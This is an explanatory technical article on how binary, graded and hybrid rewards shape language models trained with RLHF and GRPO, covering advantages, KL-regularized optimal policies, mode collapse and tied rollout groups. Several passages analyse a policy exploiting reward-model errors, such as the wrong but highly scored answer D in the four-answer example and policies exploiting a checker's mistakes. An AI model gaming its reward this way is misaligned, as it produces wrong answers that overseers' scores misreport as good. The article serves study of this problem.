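# Binary, graded and hybrid rewards in fine-tuning language models with human feedback

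## How a reward trains a language model, and what its shape is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. The model writes answers to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each answer receives a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Developers have since applied the same method to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

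Whoever sets up such training has to decide whether the reward will be pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a combination of a check and a score. Some changes to the reward's values have no effect on the trained model, while others that look equally harmless change it considerably. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a reward changes the model.

### From comparisons to a score

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, divides the process into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by training it on example answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the language model.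 The model being trained in this step is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. To keep the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before the third step, developers add a KL penalty that grows as the two move apart. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran an early version of this on GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. Their labelers read four continuations of a text and picked the best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style of the model's writing, and people then preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarising articles took 60,000 choices. In early trials the team had asked for absolute scores, but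 people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. The labelers therefore only chose between answers, and the graded score came from fitting a reward model to their choices. Even when annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, the usual practice, according to the RLHF Book, is to keep only which answer they preferred. Meta included the strength of the preference in the loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing the gains diminish.

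The fitting usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$, let $y_c$ be the answer a person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The model sets the probability of that choice at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the recorded comparisons:

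$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the data don't determine where zero lies on the scale. The scale also has no maximum, since a wider gap in the right direction always lowers the loss a little further.

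### From a score to a change in the model

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The algorithms in common use all build on the policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer $y$ more probable. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer scored than a baseline. The update makes the answer more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of $A$ scales the update.

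Why subtract a baseline at all? Suppose every answer to a prompt scores between 7 and 9. Without a baseline, each sampled answer gets a strong push upward, the poor ones included. Over very many samples this comes out right, because probabilities must sum to one and the stronger pushes win. Over a handful of samples it is mostly noise. Subtracting a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the answer removes much of the noise and leaves the average update where it was:

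$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most early RLHF, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict future reward. The critic is usually about as large as the policy. PPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy from the version that generated them.

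Training a critic costs memory, and it is hard to do well when the reward model scores only the last token of an answer. For these reasons Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without one. The policy answers the same prompt several times, 64 times in their own runs, and these answers form a rollout group. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

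$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token of the answer receives that same advantage. Since all the answers in a group respond to one prompt, the group mean also adjusts for how hard the prompt is.

If a model writes a group of eight answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct, that answer gets reward 1 and the other seven get 0. The group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is $(1-0.125)/0.331$, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer's is $-0.125/0.331$, or about −0.38. The advantages sum to zero because the one large positive advantage balances the seven small negative ones. With four correct answers, each correct answer would get +1 and each wrong answer −1. With seven correct answers, the single wrong answer would get about −2.65. A group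 in which all eight answers get the same reward produces no advantages.

Now suppose the same eight answers receive marks for partial progress: 1.0 for the correct one, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.312. The correct answer's advantage falls to about +2.08. The answer with 0.6 now gets +0.80, though it is still wrong, and the two with 0 get −1.12 each. With the same policy, prompt and answers, training would now make three wrong answers more probable. This is an improvement if those answers help the policy reach correct ones, and a fault if they don't.

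Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested step in the formula. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with pass/fail rewards the division changes the training objective, while the subtraction does not. If $p$ is the policy's chance of passing a prompt, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whereas plain policy-gradient training maximises the average of $p$. The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 4.6 at a 5% pass rate and 2 at 50%. A small gain on a prompt that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes therefore counts more than twice as much as the same gain on a prompt it passes half the time. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. In the eight-answer example, it would give +0.875 to the correct answer and −0.125 to each wrong one, so the values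 are smaller but the seven-to-one ratio is the same.

### Binary, graded and hybrid rewards

The shape of a reward is the set of values it can take and the rule that assigns them to answers. A binary reward has two values, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For example, a mathematics answer gets 1 if its final number matches the answer key. A graded reward has more than two values, either a few levels or a continuous scale. The standard example is the Bradley-Terry score of a chatbot's reply. A hybrid reward combines a binary check with a graded score. A program could get 0 if it fails its tests and a score for readability if it passes.

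A reward's shape is easy to confuse with three of its other properties: the scale of its numbers, where in the answer it arrives, and whether a program or a learned model produces it.

### Scale: shifting, multiplying and bending

Adding 10 to every reward in a group raises the group mean by 10 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every GRPO advantage stays the same. With other baselines, the identity above shows that the average update also stays the same, though a critic may need time to adjust. This is useful because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a separate additive constant undetermined for each prompt.

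Multiplying every reward by a positive constant matters a little more. In RLHF the policy maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving $\beta$. Without a KL penalty, doubling the reward doubles each plain gradient step, and halving the learning rate undoes this. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 to keep the scale consistent across training. In GRPO even this effect disappears, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels any positive factor, and Shao and colleagues add the KL penalty to the loss separately, after computing the advantages.

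The choice of the two values in a binary reward therefore matters only through its effect on the strength of the penalty or the size of the step. One multiplication and one addition can turn 0 and 1 into −1 and +1, or into 3 and 50. With three or more values, a different kind of change is possible, which keeps the order of the answers but alters the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

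For example, three answers with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 have GRPO advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so training does not push the middle answer up or down. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which keeps the answers in the same order. But the advantages become −0.98, −0.39 and +1.37, so training now pushes the middle answer down.

The effect can be much larger with preference scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers to the same prompt, one that people would prefer to a reference answer 99% of the time and another that they would prefer to it 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already good, hardly anyone would care which of the two they got. But their Bradley-Terry scores differ by about 2.3 points. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of one answer over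 another by the exponential of their difference in reward, so it favours the second answer by an extra factor of 10. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the preference probability, the factor is 1.01, even though both rewards rank all answers to the prompt identically.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any monotone transformation of the true reward that preserves their order is sufficient. That is correct for picking the best of several finished answers, where only the order counts. A policy gradient also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so two reward models with the same ranking can train a language model quite differently.

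A nonlinear transformation also makes the constant added to a reward affect training. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 2, and a second, which fits the comparisons equally well, scores them 6 and 7. Without a transformation, the two models train the policy identically. After the log-sigmoid transformation, which takes the logarithm of $\sigma(r)$, the gap between the answers is 0.19 for the first model and 0.0016 for the second. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt before transforming the scores.

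### When the reward arrives, and what produces it

In most RLHF the whole reward arrives at the last token, but it can also be spread across the text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using Perspective, a learned toxicity detector that scores text between 0 and 1. One version of the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence had lowered the toxicity of the text so far, and negative if it had raised it. The per-sentence rewards add up to the end-of-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differ almost only in timing. On test prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the worst of four samples had an average toxicity of 0.192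 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with per-sentence rewards. The text also stayed more fluent with per-sentence rewards. Both versions used a graded reward, and the gain came from the added information about where in the text the toxicity lay.

Many experiments change the timing and shape of the reward together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *TLCR* (2024) compares three rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with PPO: an ordinary preference score at the end of the answer; a fixed +1, 0 or −1 for every token; and a continuous value between −1 and +1 for every token. The resulting models scored 4.68, 4.89 and 5.04 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions on which GPT-4 scores answers out of 10. Between the first and second rewards, the timing changes, but the scale also becomes coarser and the training uses new labels derived from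 GPT-4's corrections. Only the comparison between the second and third isolates shape, and the difference of 0.15 points is modest for an average over three runs.

The same experiments show a limit to the rule that adding a constant to the reward changes nothing. When the experimenters removed the negative token rewards, the policy's answers grew longer, since each extra token could raise the total and none could lower it. When they removed the positive ones, the answers got shorter. The baseline cancels a constant added once per answer, but a constant added to every token rewards or penalizes length.

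The last of the three properties is the reward's source, which does not determine whether the reward is binary or graded. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separates training against a learned judge of taste from training against a program. Verma's examples of programs include unit tests, exact matching and the F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a correct one and can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer can also get a binary reward from a language model by asking whether an answer is correct and accepting only yes or no. Such a model is a verifier, a term that covers any program or model that judges answers correct or incorrect. An outcome reward model, in the terms of the RLHF Book, learns from labels of right and wrong and returns a probability of being right, which is a graded reward unless someone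 sets a threshold. GRPO is now closely associated with pass/fail checking, but it began with a learned reward model scoring the mathematics in *DeepSeekMath*.

### What checkable tasks can show about preferences

Many of the controlled comparisons between reward shapes come from mathematics and code, where an experimenter can train one policy on a binary reward and another on a graded one, then count correct answers by a standard independent of both rewards. Human preferences provide no such standard. Ziegler and colleagues point out that evaluating a model with the same labelers who supplied its training data shows that the policy has fitted those labelers, but not whether their choices captured what mattered.

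Preference labels are also far noisier than an answer key. In that study, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way comparisons they labelled, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summary comparisons. A small gap between two preference scores may therefore not reflect a difference that people would reliably notice, whereas one more passed test is a definite difference between two programs. The count of passed tests also has a maximum, reached when the task is done, while a Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit.

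Training set-ups also differ in their use of the KL penalty, which many projects on checkable tasks now omit. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does the same to encourage exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* also keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, a filter that relies on a two-valued reward. The penalty is important in preference training because it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Experiments without the penalty cannot show how it interacts with the reward's shape.

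Results that follow from the arithmetic carry over most safely from one source of rewards to another. For example, the advantages of eight answers depend only on their eight rewards, whether those came from a unit test or a model of human preferences. A finding that one reward shape produced more correct answers than another is a weaker guide, because it also depends on how often the checker was wrong and whether the policy could exploit its mistakes.

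## What each reward shape asks the model to become

The best policy under a given reward and KL penalty has a formula that follows from arithmetic alone. It gives the probability of every answer to a prompt, whatever the source of the rewards. Real training can produce a different policy, and the difference matters most for the variety of the model's answers.

### The best attainable policy

For a single prompt, write $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for its probability under the policy and under the reference model. Training tries to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

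$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes care of that constraint. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

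So $\log\pi(y)$ equals $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating both sides gives the best policy, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

In words: multiply each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to one. For any two answers $Z$ cancels, which leaves

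$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If their rewards differ, the odds change by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap between them, and halving $\beta$ squares that factor.

### Four answers under three rewards

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers. A is plain and correct, B is excellent and correct, C is wrong, and D is wrong but gets a high score from the reward model. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

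A binary reward gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, a pass multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{2}\approx 7.39$ and a fail leaves it unchanged. The weights become 2.96, 0.74, 0.30 and 0.20, and dividing by their total of 4.19 gives the probabilities in the table. The graded scores are 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0, so the reward model wrongly ranks D first. The hybrid rewards are 0.8, 1.0, 0 and 0.2. The check determines whether an answer falls in the upper or lower band, and the score sets its position within that band, much as in the verifier-gated reward HERO.

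| Policy | A (plain, correct) | B (excellent, correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong, appealing) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Binary, β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Graded, β = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid, β = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Binary, β = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
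| Graded, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Hybrid, β = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Under the binary reward, A stays four times as likely as B at every value of $\beta$. The policy gives correct answers more often, but those answers are no better on average and no less varied than before. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy approaches the reference model with its failing answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence of all the policies that always pass.

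The graded reward shifts probability between every pair of answers with different scores. It nearly doubles the share of the excellent answer, but it also doubles the share of D, and the policy ends up slightly less accurate than the reference model. A weaker penalty makes this much worse. The problem comes from D's score alone. If the reward model had given D a 0, the same graded reward with $\beta=0.1$ would put 93% of the probability on B. No binary reward that passes both A and B could do that.

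A pass/fail check can also be wrong about D, but the damage is limited. If the check passed D, the best policy would give it a probability of 0.27 at $\beta=0.5$. Shrinking $\beta$ would never raise that above 0.29, which is D's share of the three passing answers' total probability in the reference model. With the graded score, D's probability approaches 1 as $\beta$ shrinks, and it does so sooner when errors are heavy-tailed, with a few bad answers getting enormous scores.

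The hybrid reward falls between the binary and graded rewards. It raises B's share of the correct answers from 20% to 27% at $\beta=0.5$, and to 65% at $\beta=0.1$, while the check keeps D's inflated score from lifting it above a correct answer. The benefit depends on the check classifying D correctly.

### How far a given penalty lets the policy move

For a binary reward the formula also gives the pass rate of the best policy. If the reference model passes a prompt with probability $p_0$, the best policy passes it with probability

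$$p^*=\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-p_0)+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The same $\beta$ therefore affects easy and hard prompts very differently. At $\beta=0.5$, a 50% pass rate rises to 88%, while a 1% pass rate rises to only 7%. Dymetman rearranges the formula to find the $\beta$ that would produce a chosen pass rate. For a 90% target, $\beta$ is 0.455 if the reference model passes half the time and 0.23 if it passes a tenth of the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target pass rate and calculate $\beta$ from it, because a pass rate is easier to interpret than $\beta$.

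GRPO changes this calculation because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes GRPO with binary rewards when it runs in rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy. If that policy passes with probability $p$, the gap between a pass and a fail grows from 1 to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is always at least 2. The best policy in each round still multiplies all passing answers by one factor and all failing answers by another, so A and B keep their four-to-one ratio. In the four-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, one round raises the pass rate to 98%, and the next raises it to almost exactly 100%. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that the network can represent any policy and that each round finds the best one. Under those conditions, a given $\beta$ restrains GRPO much less than it would under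 the plain formula.

Developers also tend to set $\beta$ far below 0.5. At $\beta=0.001$, a difference of 0.01 between two scores multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so even with a graded reward, the best policy gives nearly all its probability to the top-scoring answer.

### Does a binary reward preserve variety?

The formula shows that the best policy under a binary reward keeps passing answers in the reference model's proportions, because the reward treats them all alike. To conclude that training on a binary reward preserves the variety of good answers, one must also assume that keeping those proportions amounts to keeping variety, that the KL penalty is switched on, that the network can represent the best policy, and that training reaches it.

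#### Proportions and variety

The formula preserves the relative odds of any two passing answers, but it makes styles that pass more often more common. Suppose a model writes short answers half the time and long ones half the time, and that 90% of the short answers pass but only 30% of the long ones do. The filtered model then gives short answers 75% of the time.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 if retrieved documents contradicted nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise, and relied on the KL penalty to preserve the model's existing good answers. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, and with $\beta=0.001$ the model produced overly short, uninformative replies. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 was enough to prevent this. The formula predicts some of that shortening, but some may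 have come from the policy drifting further than it had to.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object to keeping the reference model's proportions. They use "mode collapse" to mean that a policy concentrates on one kind of answer and neglects others that are just as good. If a correct answer is rare in the reference model, equal rewards keep it rare relative to the common ones, whatever the value of $\beta$. They propose adding reward to good answers that the reference model seldom gives. In the four-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, B would need an extra reward of $0.5\times\log 4\approx 0.69$ to become as likely as A. The reward is then no longer binary, because rarer correct answers earn more.

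*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the policy cannot collapse because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. That guarantee is too weak to be much use. In the table's graded row for $\beta=0.1$, C keeps a probability above zero but would turn up only about once in 6,500 samples.

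#### Training without the penalty

The argument fails if $\beta$ is zero, as it is in many recent recipes for mathematics and code. A policy that always answers A, one that always answers B and one that mixes them four to one all have an expected reward of 1. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the general result that every policy giving only correct answers is optimal, so the objective scores a collapsed policy and a varied one equally. Without the penalty, a graded reward with a single top-scoring answer is worse for variety, because its only optimal policy always gives that answer, which is D in the example.

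Since the objective is indifferent, the route that training takes decides the outcome. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that route in a simple setting where each answer has its own adjustable parameter and training follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. If answers $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$, then

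$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

A binary reward gives two correct answers the same advantage, so the more probable one gains probability faster, and its lead grows faster as it widens. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable. However, they treat the advantage as roughly constant when they describe this feedback loop, whereas it shrinks towards zero as the pass rate nears 100%.

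Solving these equations for the four-answer example shows that, before then, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from 4 to about 14 when the pass rate reaches 90%, and to about 67 when it reaches 99%. At 99%, B's probability has fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although B earned full reward every time it appeared. For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast this happens but not the path the probabilities follow. The effect could be weaker in a real language model, because its answers share parameters and an update that favours one correct answer may also make similar ones more likely.

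#### Sampling a handful of answers

Because training samples answers in small groups, chance can also separate answers that start out equally likely. If one happens to appear more often in a group, its probability rises more, which makes it more likely to appear in the next group. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups, nothing directly raises its probability, and updates that favour other answers lower it.

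The KL penalty counteracts this, but a small one may be too weak. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy over 300 possible answers with two groups of correct ones, all earning a reward of 1. They used batches of 8, 16 or 32 samples and set $\beta$ to 0.01 or 0.05. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the correct groups fell below one expected sample per batch within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered over the next 200 steps. Some runs began close to that threshold, with the smaller group starting at about 1.5 expected samples per batch in the most lopsided setting. But the probabilities of the two correct groups also diverged when they started equal, and they generally diverged more with smaller batches.

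#### Best policies that training doesn't find

A policy can collapse even without sampling noise. Dymetman shows that a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the best policy. When $\beta$ is tiny, a policy can therefore lose a great deal of variety with almost no drop in its objective, while every wrong answer still loses nearly a full point of reward.

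In the four-answer example with a binary reward, suppose one policy always answers A, while another keeps A and B in their four-to-one proportion but is wrong 1% of the time. At $\beta=0.01$, the collapsed policy scores 0.991 and the varied one 0.984, and the best possible score is 0.993. At $\beta=0.5$, the varied policy scores higher, with 0.67 against 0.54. So if a network can't represent the filtered model exactly, a small $\beta$ may make a nearly deterministic policy the best one it can represent. This could plausibly happen with language models, because memorizing one correct answer is easier than reproducing the right proportions over all of them.

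Dymetman tests the idea on sequences of three tokens, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At $\beta=0.5$ it still spreads its probability over about 19 of the 27 sequences. At $\beta=0.1$ it produces one passing sequence 97% of the time and almost never produces most of the other eight. More surprisingly, a policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when $\beta$ was small, even though Dymetman computed every gradient exactly. Early in training, the push towards a higher pass rate concentrated the policy on a few sequences before the penalty could correct this. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate $\beta$ largely avoided the problem.

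#### Evidence from language models

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The reward was 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise. The metric was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Repeating the same attempts lowers this chance at high $k$. With no penalty ($\beta=0$), GRPO did much better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original model overtook it by 16 attempts. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO model produced 16 identical proofs. With $\beta=0.1$, GRPO still improved on single attempts, and its pass@256 was only slightly below the original model's.

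So in practice an active penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy somewhat. By the formula, a penalty of 0.1 should hardly limit accuracy, since even a prompt that the reference model passes once in a thousand tries would reach a 96% pass rate. Yet the model trained with the penalty turned fewer problems into easy ones than the model trained without it. The formula covers only prompts used in training, and the test problems were new to both models, but the most likely explanation is that 200 training steps did not get near the best policy. The penalty seems to have preserved variety mostly by limiting how far the policy moved during training.

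Other work finds the same trade-off. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that GRPO with a KL penalty ($\beta=0.04$) collapsed later in a long run on mathematics but reached much lower accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without a KL penalty, and that the penalty helps if the reference model is already capable but hinders learning if it is weak. The loss of variety does not always show up as lower coverage. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on mathematics, and GRPO raised its average pass@1 from 20.9% to 24.8% and its pass@8 slightly, from 44.2% to 45.4%.

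All of these experiments use checkable problems, where one correct answer is usually enough. When a user asks for a story or advice, losing alternatives is more of a defect in itself, but the Lean results can't show how large that loss would be. Preference training also tends to keep the KL penalty, which removes one cause of collapse.

A graded reward does not ensure that a model learns to produce rare excellent answers, even when it scores them correctly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) trained models to optimise code, a task with a continuous reward. Models trained with GRPO or a similar method, RLOO, collapsed into copying the input program unchanged. Models trained with a method that gives extra weight to rare high rewards found programs that ran 7.7 times as fast, taking the best of 1,024 samples. Faster programs earned a higher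 reward under all of these methods, but a model that seldom samples one has little chance to learn from it.

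## Training when every sampled answer gets the same score

In GRPO, when all the answers in a rollout group get the same score, each has an advantage of zero, whether they all fail or all pass. Such ties are unusual with a continuous preference score but routine with a binary reward on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

### How often a whole group ties

Suppose the policy passes a prompt with probability $p$ and the group contains $G$ independent answers. The chance that all of them get the same score is

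$$p^G+(1-p)^G,$$

where the first term is the chance that they all pass and the second is the chance that they all fail.

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 95% gives the same figures as 5%. The model therefore learns little from prompts it can't yet solve or, later in training, from those it has mastered.

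A group of answers that all get the same score can still affect training if the loss includes a KL penalty, as in the original GRPO. Its only effect is then to pull the policy back towards the reference model.

GRPO gives hard prompts a boost by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, but ties weaken this boost. At a 1% pass rate, the boost is about tenfold with very large groups but averages only about 2.6-fold with groups of eight, because in 92% of those groups all eight answers fail and there are no score differences to scale up.

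### A check that never passes

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about a user's past conversations, using notes retrieved from those conversations. Their single graphics card could handle groups of only four answers. At first, an answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise, plus up to 0.2 for correct formatting. The reward for matching was zero at every step of a run of several hundred steps, so the model could learn only the formatting.

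They then replaced exact matching with the F1 score for word overlap. By the fifth step, the average task reward was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which was enough variation for training to proceed.

The exact-match check was probably part of the problem, along with the difficulty of the task. In one of He and colleagues' test examples, the reference answer is "Spotify", and a trained model replied with a full sentence saying that the user had been listening to indie and alternative rock on Spotify. A language model acting as judge gave that reply 5 out of 5. Exact matching would give it 0, and F1 gives it only about 0.13, because 13 of its 14 words are not in the reference answer. A binary verifier that accepted paraphrases would have passed some of these answers, but He and colleagues didn't try one. They also couldn't use groups of about 128 answers, the size at which exact matching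 had worked in earlier research.

The new reward gave the policy a training signal, but F1 rose only slightly, from 0.119 to at most 0.131 on one test set and from 0.141 to at most 0.155 on the other.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A tied group is a sampled version of a more general condition, in which the reward hardly distinguishes between the answers that the policy is likely to give. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance for a prompt $x$ and policy $\pi$:

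$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The second form is half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. For a binary reward with pass rate $p$, it equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%.

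Their main theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and the average is over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound holds for both the score used in training and the true reward that the score is meant to track.

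The proof builds on an earlier result that the gradient shrinks towards zero along with the reward variance. A small gradient might still grow quickly once training began, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the policy starts on a plateau and can't leave it quickly.

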